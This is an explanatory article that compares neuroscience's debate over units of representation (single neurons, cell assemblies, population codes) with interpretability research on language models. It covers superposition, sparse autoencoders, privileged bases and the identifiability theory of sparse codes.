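# Neurons, cell assemblies and features: what neuroscience's debate over units implies for interpretability

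## The debate in neuroscience and the choice of units in interpretability

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple elements whose joint activity produces behaviour. The human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, or neurons. An artificial network has thousands or millions of numerical elements that engineers, by a loose analogy, also call neurons. Researchers can record both kinds of element one at a time, and in both fields they disagree about which parts to treat as meaningful. A single neuron might represent a face or a word, but so might a group of neurons that fire together or a pattern of activity across the whole population. Any of these can be a *unit*, which is whatever an analysis treats as the basic part that represents or computes something.

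Neuroscientists have argued about the choice of units since the mid-twentieth century. The same question came up in *interpretability*, the study of what artificial networks learn and why they behave as they do, once people began to inspect trained networks neuron by neuron.

### Hebb's cell assembly

The oldest of the modern proposals began with a clinical puzzle. In *The Organization of Behavior*, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb (1949) asked how a man could have an IQ of 160 or more after surgeons had removed a prefrontal lobe, and how a woman could score 115 after losing the right half of her cortex. Hebb favoured the explanation that a concept, once formed, can survive damage that would have prevented it from forming. This left open what a concept is in terms of nerve cells, and how it survives the loss of so many of them.

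The existing theories did not help much. In switchboard theory, learning builds connections from sensory cells to motor cells, as in a telephone exchange. In field theory, the cortex is a uniform medium in which the distribution of excitation matters, but the particular cells do not. Hebb kept the connections but used them mainly to link cells within the brain to one another.

Hebb's mechanism assumes that if cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, something grows or changes in one or both cells that makes A better at firing B. Suppose a person often looks at the same simple shape. The shape excites cells in the primary visual cortex, which send fibres to scattered points in neighbouring areas. A scattered set of cells there, mixed in with unrelated cells, fires each time the shape returns. Every cell connects to many others, so some members of the set will happen to help fire other members,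 and the synapses, or junctions, between them strengthen. Some chains of connections lead back to where they started. After enough repetition, the set holds together as an irregular three-dimensional lattice, and activity can travel around it for about half a second after the stimulus stops. This is the *cell assembly*, a group of brain neurons that repeatedly fire together and, on the theory, act as one unit. One assembly can set off the next, and Hebb identified such a series with thought.

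No single cell in an assembly is essential. Hebb supposed that if excitation can reach a point in the lattice by five routes, any three might keep the whole assembly active, so different cells may fire on different occasions. The membership also changes during learning, as some cells stop firing in time with the rest and others join. A researcher who lists the cells that fired at one moment therefore has at best a sample of the assembly.

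Hebb admitted that little of this had been observed, and wrote that as neurophysiology his two central chapters "go beyond the bounds of useful speculation". Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, thinks that the assembly may be Hebb's most important contribution, ahead of his far more famous rule about synapses. Yet Li, Liu and Tsien (2016), in *Theory of Connectivity*, complained that the concept "still remains ill-defined", and listed the size of an assembly among the open questions. *Thinking in circuits* mentions proposals that range from a small piece of brain to cells spread across distant regions. The timescale has also changed from half a second. According to *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, recent work has generally settled on joint firing within a few dozen milliseconds at most. Two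 laboratories that both report assemblies may therefore have found different kinds of things.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, made the case for the single cell in a 1972 paper, *Single Units and Sensation*. He had earlier found neurons in the frog that fire in response to particular visual stimuli. Neuroscientists call such cells feature detectors, and they call the pattern that makes one fire its trigger feature. The 1972 paper generalised from such findings in five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces.

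Barlow argued that a description of what a single nerve cell transmits to others, and of how it responds to what they transmit, is complete enough for understanding how the nervous system functions. He also proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as fully as possible with the fewest active neurons. In his account, experience and development match neurons' trigger features, the patterns that make them fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large stock of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as a word can name. Faster firing in such a neuron corresponds to greater certainty that its trigger feature is present.

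Barlow proposed that several high-level neurons are active at once and that what a person sees depends on the combination, much as the meaning of a sentence depends on several words. This is weaker than the claim that the brain keeps one cell for each familiar object. It is still a doctrine about single neurons because, in his account, each active cell has its own meaning, which an observer could work out without recording the others.

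David Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, agreed with Barlow that no further observer inside the brain watches the cells, so perception has to end in their activity. But in a passage quoted by Information Philosopher, Marr objected that Barlow had left out the computational theory, the account of what problem the cells solve. The objection applies equally to assemblies or any other unit, because a correct list of a system's parts may not explain what the system is for.

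### Single neurons, assemblies and population codes

Eichenbaum (2018) asked in *Barlow versus Hebb* when neuroscience should abandon feature detectors for assemblies. By then, recordings from the higher parts of the brain had become hard to reconcile with Barlow's view that single neurons act as feature detectors. The article draws on work in the inferotemporal cortex (important for recognising objects), the prefrontal cortex (important for planning and following rules) and the hippocampus (important for memory). Neurons there show *mixed selectivity*, meaning that one neuron responds to a combination of several task variables, such as a certain object in a certain place. Their tuning also changes with the demands of the task.

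Both findings weaken the link between fast firing and certainty about one trigger feature. If a neuron fires for a cup on the left and for a key on the right, other neurons are needed to tell which of the two is there. Eichenbaum concluded that cell assemblies are the better candidate for the basic unit, and pointed to new analyses that show how whole populations of neurons organise knowledge relevant to a task.

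The contrast between Barlow and Hebb leaves out a third possibility, the *population code*, in which a representation depends on the joint activity of many neurons and cannot be read from any one of them. Suppose we record from a hundred neurons while an animal looks at a cup. If single neurons are the units, three or four of the hundred each mean something like "handle" or "cup", and the experimenter can ignore the rest. If assemblies are the units, perhaps twenty neurons form a group that becomes active for cups, although each member also fires for other things, and one could in principle list the members. In a population code, there is no such list. The cup corresponds to a pattern of firing rates across all hundred neurons, and a slightly larger cup to a slightly different pattern. A well-known example is the population vector, which combines the preferred directions of many neurons into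 one estimate of a movement. When the quantity represented varies continuously, as the size of the cup does, the patterns may lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface in the space of all possible activity, with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

Mixed selectivity counts against the single neuron as the unit, but it helps very little in deciding between assemblies and a population code, because one neuron can take part in many representations in either case. To decide between them, researchers have to find out whether the activity falls into bounded groups that recur. People often overlook the distinction because both ideas involve many neurons and require recording many at once. *Thinking in circuits* maintains it by placing assemblies at a level between the single neuron and whole brain areas.

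Adopting a larger unit need not mean discarding the neuron. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a partial shift towards seeing ensembles as the real functional units, after the focus on single cells fell short in associative and motor cortex. It adds that individual neurons remain the components that compute. The unit that represents something may therefore differ in size from the unit that computes it, and people arguing about "the" unit can go wrong by assuming the two are the same.

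### From artificial neurons to directions

Most language models today are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function. In the simplest case, this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An *MLP neuron* is one coordinate of the hidden layer after the nonlinearity. Together, the coordinates form the activation vector, a point in activation space.

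The single neuron at first looked like a good unit for interpretability too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2015 and 2016, researchers examined individual neurons by hand in recurrent networks, an older design for handling text. They found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation, though nobody had trained the networks to have them. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had already discussed in 1986 how a concept might be spread over several units, an idea known as distributed representation. But individual neurons were easy to pick out, and researchers could interpret some of them.

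Many artificial neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An investigator learns rather little from knowing that such a neuron is active. Polysemanticity clearly resembles mixed selectivity, although mixed selectivity is narrower because it involves a combination of variables in one task rather than unrelated inputs.

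The next candidate was the *direction*, a fixed weighted combination of neurons, which is a vector in activation space. To find how strongly a direction is present, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds the results. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Earlier work had already given evidence that directions could carry meaning, notably "vector arithmetic" on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Bricken and colleagues reasoned that if many directions are interpretable, there may be a basic set from which the more complex ones arise. They called the members of that set features.

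There is still a reason to expect neurons to matter, at least in the MLP. The MLP has a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other axes, so features are more likely to line up with them. These axes are privileged because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, one cannot freely rotate the hidden layer without changing what the network computes. A purely linear stage has no privileged basis, because one can rotate its activations, apply the reverse rotation inside the next weights, and get exactly the same output. However, a privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with neurons. The language-model neuron that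 responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests is in an MLP with ReLU.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, few of which are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the activation vector scores 1 along the first arrow and −½ along each of the others, and a ReLU can remove the negative scores. If the first two features are equally active, each scores only ½. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero. The scheme therefore works only when features are *sparse*, meaning absent most of the time. Interference is milder in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, which can hold a great many directions that overlap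 only slightly. An individual neuron is one axis of the space, and it will appear polysemantic because several feature directions partly align with it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, one remedy is to train networks without it. Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on this before giving it up. They trained networks to have sparse activations, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That limit eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

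*Towards Monosemanticity* uses a model with a single neuron, which either fires or does not, to explain why training can favor polysemantic neurons. The data have four mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the neuron is now polysemantic. Because training a language model to predict text rewards this sort of ambiguity, the paper turns to decomposing a network that has already been trained.

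Their tool was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. The method descends from sparse coding, and so, in part, from neuroscience: Barez and colleagues trace it to work that includes a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used a sparse code to model cells in the visual cortex. Written out, with the penalty in its usual form, the SAE is:

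```
encoder:         f_i(x) = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )_i
reconstruction:  x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i
loss:            ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i(x)|
```

Here `x` is the activation vector of the network under study, with one number per neuron. The encoder subtracts a learned offset `b_d`, multiplies by a learned matrix `W_e`, adds a second learned offset `b_e`, and sets negative values to zero. The i-th entry of the result, `f_i(x)`, is the activation of feature i on that input. Each feature also has a direction `d_i`, a vector of length 1 in activation space that forms one column of the decoder's weight matrix. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results, and adds `b_d` back to produce `x̂`, the SAE's reconstruction of `x`. An *SAE feature* is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input.

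The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over the data. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the feature activations, so training favours explanations in which most are zero. The number `λ` sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, so a larger `λ` leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The length of `d_i` also has to be fixed, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making anything sparser.

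Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. Sparsity makes it conceivable to work out thousands of feature values from 512 neuron activations, but finding the exact sparsest solution is computationally intractable in general. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method, partly so that it would run on billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the network can probably extract the features that the SAE finds.

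Bricken and colleagues declined to take a side on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models pointed to something real. They set a practical standard for a good decomposition, in which an investigator should be able to interpret the conditions that activate a feature, its effects on later layers should agree with that interpretation, and the features together should account for a large share of what the layer does.

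### Circuits, and the return of neurons

A dictionary of features does not by itself explain how a network gets from its input to its output. That explanation requires a *circuit*, a small set of units and the connections among them that accounts for a particular behaviour. Research on circuits is older than the SAE. Barez and colleagues date the "Circuits" programme to 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Work on circuits in language models followed in 2022 and 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting SAE features from models with billions of parameters.

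A circuit is made of smaller units, which researchers have to choose before they can draw the connections between them. They have built circuits from both neurons and SAE features, which is one reason the older question of which unit to use remains open. In 2026 neurons have returned as a candidate, and the sequence from neurons to directions to SAE features is better read as history than as a ranking.

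### Testing a proposed unit

For a proposed unit of any of these kinds, one can ask whether it is *identifiable*, meaning that the data and stated assumptions fix one decomposition, up to trivial changes such as reordering. Accurate reconstruction alone does not guarantee this, because one can replace a set of directions with suitable mixtures of them, adjust the activations to compensate, and rebuild the same vectors. Sparsity has to select among these alternatives, and whether it can do so depends on the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart an equivalence class. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which a magnet can tell apart but looking and weighing cannot. In their assessment, a trained SAE shows that some sparse basis reconstructs the training data well,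 but leaves open whether it is the only one.

A second test is to repeat the analysis with another sample of data or another random starting point and see whether the same unit appears again. For SAEs, one can train two and compare their directions. In brains, it is less clear what should count as success. If Hebb was right that assemblies lose some cells and recruit others, a group that reappears with somewhat different cells might still be the same assembly, and a test that required an exact match would miss it.

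It also matters whether anything downstream uses the unit. A *reader* is a downstream neuron or layer that responds to it. Barlow's first dogma already implied readers, since it concerned activity that one cell transmits to others, and Buzsaki (2010) defined an assembly by its effect on a reader. In an artificial network, the usual test is *ablation*, setting a unit's activity to zero or to its average to see what changes. This is a fairly independent check on SAE features, because the training loss contains nothing about later layers. But when an ablation changes the model's behaviour on a set of prompts, Joshi and colleagues conclude only that this intervention had this effect on those prompts, not that the circuit is the behaviour's only source.

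## Theory: when data can single out a unit

Whether a unit is identifiable depends partly on mathematics, so researchers can work out some of the limits before recording from a brain or training a sparse autoencoder.

### One set of recordings, many decompositions

Suppose that hidden *sources*, such as the presence of a cup or a key, add up to produce the activity of some neurons:

```
x = A s
```

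The vector `s` holds the strength of each source, `x` holds the activity of each neuron, and each column of the matrix `A` gives the effect of one source on all the neurons. An investigator sees only `x` and wants to infer `A` and `s`. In a sparse autoencoder, the columns of `A` correspond to feature directions and the entries of `s` to feature activations.

Now take any matrix `R` that has an inverse:

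```
x = A s = (A R⁻¹)(R s)
```

The new sources `R s`, with the new directions `A R⁻¹`, reproduce every recording as well as the old ones. For example, two neurons might fire at rates 3 and 1 because a cup at strength 3 drives the first and a key at strength 1 drives the second. The same rates would result if one source of strength 4 added half its strength to each neuron, while another of strength 2 added half its strength to the first and subtracted half from the second. These alternative sources are the sum and difference of the original two, so they fit every other recording equally well.

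In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. They point out that this is a property of the model, not the estimation method. If a model is not identifiable, longer recordings and better algorithms will not help, and the investigator has to add an assumption that rules out the other parameter settings that produce the same distribution.

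### Gaussian and non-Gaussian sources

A natural assumption is that the sources vary independently, each with variance 1. The investigator can then transform the data so that they too are uncorrelated with variance 1, after which `R` can only be a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection. How much further the investigator can narrow down `R` depends on the shape of the sources' distributions.

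If the sources are Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve, one can get no further. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources is

```
p(s1, s2) = (1/2π) · exp( −(s1² + s2²)/2 )
```

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the two sources is a round cloud, and it looks the same after any rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a counting argument. Apart from their means, Gaussian data carry no information beyond their covariances. There are about n²/2 of these for n neurons, and `A` has n² unknown entries.

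Two independent sources that are uniform on an interval fill a square instead. Rotate the square by 45 degrees and it becomes a diamond, which anyone can tell from a square. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), which neuroscientists also use to look for cell assemblies, exploits departures from the Gaussian shape to find the original axes. The proof that this works is short for two sources. Let y1 and y2 be candidate sources obtained by rotating s1 and s2 through an angle θ. If the candidates are independent as well, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of y1 plus a function of y2, so its mixed second derivative is zero:

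```
0 = ∂² log p / ∂y1 ∂y2 = cos θ · sin θ · [ (log p1)″(s1) − (log p2)″(s2) ]
```

If cos θ · sin θ is zero, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise the two second derivatives must be equal for every combination of s1 and s2, so both are the same constant. Only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative, so both sources must be Gaussian. This proof requires smooth densities, but a more general theorem from the 1950s also covers cases like the square.

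Sparse sources are very far from Gaussian. Suppose a source is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equals +3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1. Its *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 10, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Mixing two such sources at 45 degrees lowers the kurtosis to 6.5, because sums of independent quantities are closer to Gaussian than their parts. An investigator can therefore look for the sources by rotating the axes until the components are as non-Gaussian as possible. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain unknown, but this rarely matters.

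The matrix `A` can also be sparse. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), the rotation can be identifiable even for Gaussian sources if each source affects only some of the observed variables, in a suitable pattern.

These results do not generally hold for nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois that takes any two observed variables and produces a function of them that is independent of the first. Since the first variable can be transformed in any way beforehand, there are infinitely many pairs of "independent components". The model can become identifiable if the data have extra structure, such as each source depending on its own past, which is a reasonable assumption for many brain recordings.

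### Constraints that single out neurons

ICA finds sources but does not explain why a source should line up with one neuron. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) offer an explanation for the brain's case in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* They argue that a few simple biological constraints break a network's symmetries, which are changes to individual neurons that leave the overall computation the same.

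- *Scale.* One could double a neuron's firing and halve its outgoing connections without affecting its readers. But spikes and strong synapses both use energy, so some scales are cheaper than others.
- *Rotation.* One could replace two neurons' activities with rotated mixtures of them and adjust the connections to compensate. But a firing rate cannot be negative, and many rotations would require negative rates.
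- *Permutation.* One could swap two neurons along with all their connections. But long connections take up space and energy, so it matters where a neuron sits. Neurons also come in genetic types, such as excitatory and inhibitory cells, which cannot simply trade places.

Whittington and Dorrell illustrate the rotation case with two neurons that represent two independent factors. Each factor is uniform between 0 and 1, and the energy is the average of the summed squared activities. In the aligned code, each neuron represents one factor. The average square of each factor is 1/3, so the energy is 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.667.

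If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries (s1 + s2)/√2 and the other carries (s2 − s1)/√2. The second expression can be as low as −0.71, so that neuron needs a constant 0.71 added to keep its rate from going negative. Each neuron then has an average squared activity of 0.583, for a total of 1.167. The rotation doesn't change the total, because it preserves the length of every activity vector, so the whole increase of 0.5 comes from the added constant.

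This advantage depends on how the factors vary together. The table gives the cost of both codes for four datasets, with each neuron's activity shifted as low as possible without becoming negative.

| How the two factors vary | Aligned code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, filling the square | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| Equal 90% of the time, otherwise independent | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| Always equal | 0.667 | 0.667 |
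| Filling only the diamond inside the square | 0.583 | 0.333 |

In the second row, the factors have a correlation of 0.9 and the aligned code has the same advantage as before. One factor is still occasionally high while the other is low, so the rotated code still needs its constant. When the factors are always equal, this never happens and the aligned code loses its advantage. In the last row, the factors are uncorrelated, but the rotated code does much better because all four corners of the square are missing from the data.

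Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this into a theorem. It concerns linear codes with nonnegative activity, more neurons than factors, and squared costs on both activity and weights. Write a and b for the two factors after subtracting their means, with each scaled so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The cheapest code is aligned if every neuron that mixes the factors, with weights w1 and w2, satisfies

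```
( min (w1·a + w2·b) )² + 2·w1·w2·cov(a, b)  >  (w1·min a)² + (w2·min b)²
```

where cov(a, b) is the covariance. If some mixture violates the inequality, the cheapest code contains mixed neurons. For the independent factors above and a neuron that takes their difference, the left side is 1 and the right side 0.5, so keeping the factors apart is cheaper. If the factors never differ by more than 0.2, the left side is below 0.04 and mixing wins. The plain 45-degree code would still be slightly more expensive than the aligned one in that case, but the theorem allows extra neurons and other weights, and some code of that kind is cheaper than both.

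Dorrell and colleagues then tried nonlinear networks. In one task, a network with ReLU units received images with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With energy costs and activity constrained to be nonnegative, the hidden neurons specialised in "what" or "where". Removing combinations at the corners of the range produced mixed neurons, while removing the diagonal did not. Dorrell and colleagues use the same principle to explain why grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places in an environment, change their pattern near rewards in some experiments and not in others.

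The theory offers a possible explanation for mixed selectivity that has little to do with whether the unit is the single neuron or the population. A brain area might tend to encode one factor per neuron and still contain many mixed cells, because certain combinations of factors never occurred in the experiment or in the animal's life. Whittington and Dorrell also use the theory to defend recording from single neurons. Place cells, which fire at particular locations, and grid cells look much alike when each population's activity is projected onto a few dimensions, but their individual responses suggest different mechanisms. Whittington and Dorrell concede that their wider thesis "is a long way from substantiated", especially for areas like vision, where nobody knows the algorithm.

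### Which axes a transformer favours

An MLP in a transformer meets some of the same conditions. Its nonlinearity gives it a privileged basis, ReLU keeps activity nonnegative, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, acts as an energy constraint on connections. So it is reasonable to check MLP neurons for meaning before looking at arbitrary directions.

The theorem does not predict that each neuron in a language model will have one meaning. It assumes more neurons than factors, whereas superposition involves fewer. Many combinations of features also never occur in text. A passage cannot be Python without being computer code, so a neuron for "code other than Python", which mixes the two features, may be more efficient than separate neurons for "code" and "Python". Many language models also use smoother functions than ReLU that let activity go slightly negative.

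The *residual stream*, by contrast, has no built-in privileged basis. It is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, and every block reads from it and adds to it through matrices of weights. One can therefore rotate the stream freely if one adjusts the weights to compensate. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates it in models as large as LLAMA2-70B, without changing the output, to make the numbers easier to store in four bits. However, normalisation layers often multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which ties the layers to particular axes until one moves the gains into the neighbouring weights.

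In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some coordinates of the stream stand out. This would not happen if the axes were arbitrary, because features would then spread over many coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. Kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector was also far above 3. It should be about 3 if features point in random directions, because the coordinates of a random direction look Gaussian, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activity.

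To find the cause, they first removed the parts of normalisation that depend on the axes, and the outliers remained. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the axes in which the layers compute. When every layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so transformers do not need these special axes. That left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, as the most likely cause.

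What a model learns under Adam depends on the choice of axes, because Adam divides the update of each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. At the first step, this reduces every nonzero gradient to its sign. If two weights have gradients of 2 and 1, Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradients to 0.71 and 2.12. Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1), but the original move is (0, 1.41) in the new axes.

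In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) proves that changing a model's axes leaves the function Adam learns unaffected only if the change reorders the axes or flips their signs. With plain gradient descent, any rotation leaves the learned function unaffected. The same is true of Muon, a newer algorithm that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function but had different rotations inside each attention head. With Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%. *Sliding Networks* (2026) argues similarly that, in the residual stream, gradient descent preserves a common rotation throughout training, while Adam can break it after one update.

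Experiments on the stream mostly support this. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models and found a kurtosis of about 140 with Adam, 70 with the related method RMSProp and 3 with gradient descent. The model trained with gradient descent also learned least well, which complicates the comparison. But a version of Adam that keeps its running averages in rotated axes removed the outliers without harming performance.

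Changing the optimiser alone does not always remove favoured axes. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon throughout. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single normalisation gain for all coordinates and an extra matrix next to the embeddings, while still training the embeddings with Adam. Elhage and colleagues changed the normalisation but kept Adam, and still saw outliers. The optimiser and the normalisation can probably each create favoured axes, so changing only one may not remove them.

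This doesn't make the favoured axes good units. The same coordinates have extreme values whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are by-products of the optimiser that don't correspond to anything in the text. In the residual stream, an investigator has to look for directions, and usually has to assume sparsity to choose among them.

### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions holds only d directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but far more that are nearly so. Two random directions of length 1 have a dot product of typically about 1/√d, and large values are exponentially rare. It follows that one can always find

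```
N = e^(d·ε²/4)
```

directions in which no two have a dot product beyond ±ε. With ε = 0.1 and 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 28,000 directions. With 8,192 dimensions, it gives about 780 million. In small spaces it is useless: for 512 dimensions it guarantees fewer than four directions, although 512 perpendicular ones obviously fit.

This is the capacity argument for superposition. It shows that a network has room for many more features than neurons, but not that the network uses that room or that anyone can recover the features when several are active at once.

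### When a sparse code is unique

Whether we can tell which features are active depends on how much their directions overlap. The *coherence* of a dictionary, written μ, is the largest absolute dot product between any two of its directions, each of length 1. Suppose μ is 0.1 and five features are active, each at strength 1. An inactive feature can appear to have a strength of up to 0.5, because each active feature can contribute up to 0.1. An active feature will appear to have a strength of at least 0.6, which is its own 1 minus up to 0.4 of interference from the other four. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 therefore separates active features from inactive ones. With six active features, an inactive feature can appear as high as 0.6 and an active one as low as 0.5, so an inactive feature can look stronger than an active one.

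The general result has the same cut-off. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) states it for language-model representations: a code with at most k active features is unique if

```
μ < 1/(2k − 1)
```

and among all exact reconstructions it has the smallest L1 penalty, so minimising that penalty recovers it. With μ = 0.1, this allows k up to 5. To see why, suppose two different codes with k active features produce the same vector. Subtract one from the other, and at most 2k directions cancel to zero with some set of coefficients. The direction with the largest coefficient has to be cancelled by at most 2k − 1 others, each of which overlaps with it by μ or less. That is possible only if μ(2k − 1) is at least 1.

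The three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have μ = ½, so the theorem covers only k = 1. For k = 2, uniqueness fails if activations can be negative, because the sum of the first two arrows equals the third with its sign reversed.

This condition is demanding for a real model. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time, so the theorem would require μ to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the Welch bound as the lower limit on coherence. By that bound, no dictionary of this size in the model's 2,304 dimensions can have μ below 0.020, so the requirement is barely possible in theory. But 65,536 random directions would have a largest overlap of around 0.14, and the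 theorem would then guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 4.

Learned dictionaries do not seem to reach the required spacing by themselves. Miller and colleagues found that features overlapped less when training penalised overlap. They also partly retrained the language model around the dictionary, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems held up. This suggests that much of the overlap is avoidable, although the result comes from a modified model.

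The dictionaries of autoencoders that allow only positive activations often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, one for each sign of the same quantity, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. The two directions in each pair have an absolute dot product close to 1, so the coherence theorem guarantees nothing for these dictionaries.

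Failing the test does not prove that a code is ambiguous, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *DB-KSVD* (2025) calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because the most similar pair of dictionary vectors alone determines it. A finer condition, the *restricted isometry property*, requires the reconstruction from any sparse code to have about the same length as the code itself. Two different sparse codes then cannot give the same vector, because their difference would have a nonzero length but its reconstruction would have none. Checking every combination of features in a large dictionary is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that occur in the data. They prove that if the property holds for these combinations, and each feature occurs with enough different other features, codes are nearly unique for those data. They report that the dictionaries of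 their modified autoencoders satisfy this narrower condition.

They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on some inputs. Even if two training runs found the same directions, which sparse autoencoders do not reliably do, this would not establish which features are active on a given sentence.

### From superposition to sparse codes

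*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines these pieces into a three-step argument that one can recover meaningful units from a trained network. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in 2026 as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*.

1. The world has underlying variables, such as "elephant" and "pink", that generate the data. A network trained to classify the data represents these variables up to a linear transformation.
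2. If few of the variables are active at once, sparse coding can undo the linear transformation and recover each one, up to order and scale.
3. Nobody knows the true variables, so researchers judge success by whether people find the recovered features interpretable.

The first step turns the hopeless nonlinear problem into a linear one. A theorem supports this step for a network with a linear classifier on top, trained with cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities. As an illustration, Klindt and colleagues added a vision model's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and found that the sum was close to the model's representation of a picture with both.

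A language model also has a linear classifier on top and trains with cross-entropy, because predicting the next token means choosing a class from the vocabulary, but the resemblance does not go much further. The theorem assumes that the variables lie on a sphere and that the data form clusters around the classes in a specified way. Text fits the clustering assumption poorly, because the same context can have many reasonable continuations. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, which no one can show for a large model. Finally, the result concerns the representation just before the classifier, whereas researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on middle layers.

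A more serious gap, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem requires the representation to have as many dimensions as there are variables. Under superposition it has fewer, so the proof of the first step does not cover the case in which the second step is needed. There is evidence that language models represent many features linearly, but in this argument that is an assumption, not a consequence of training.

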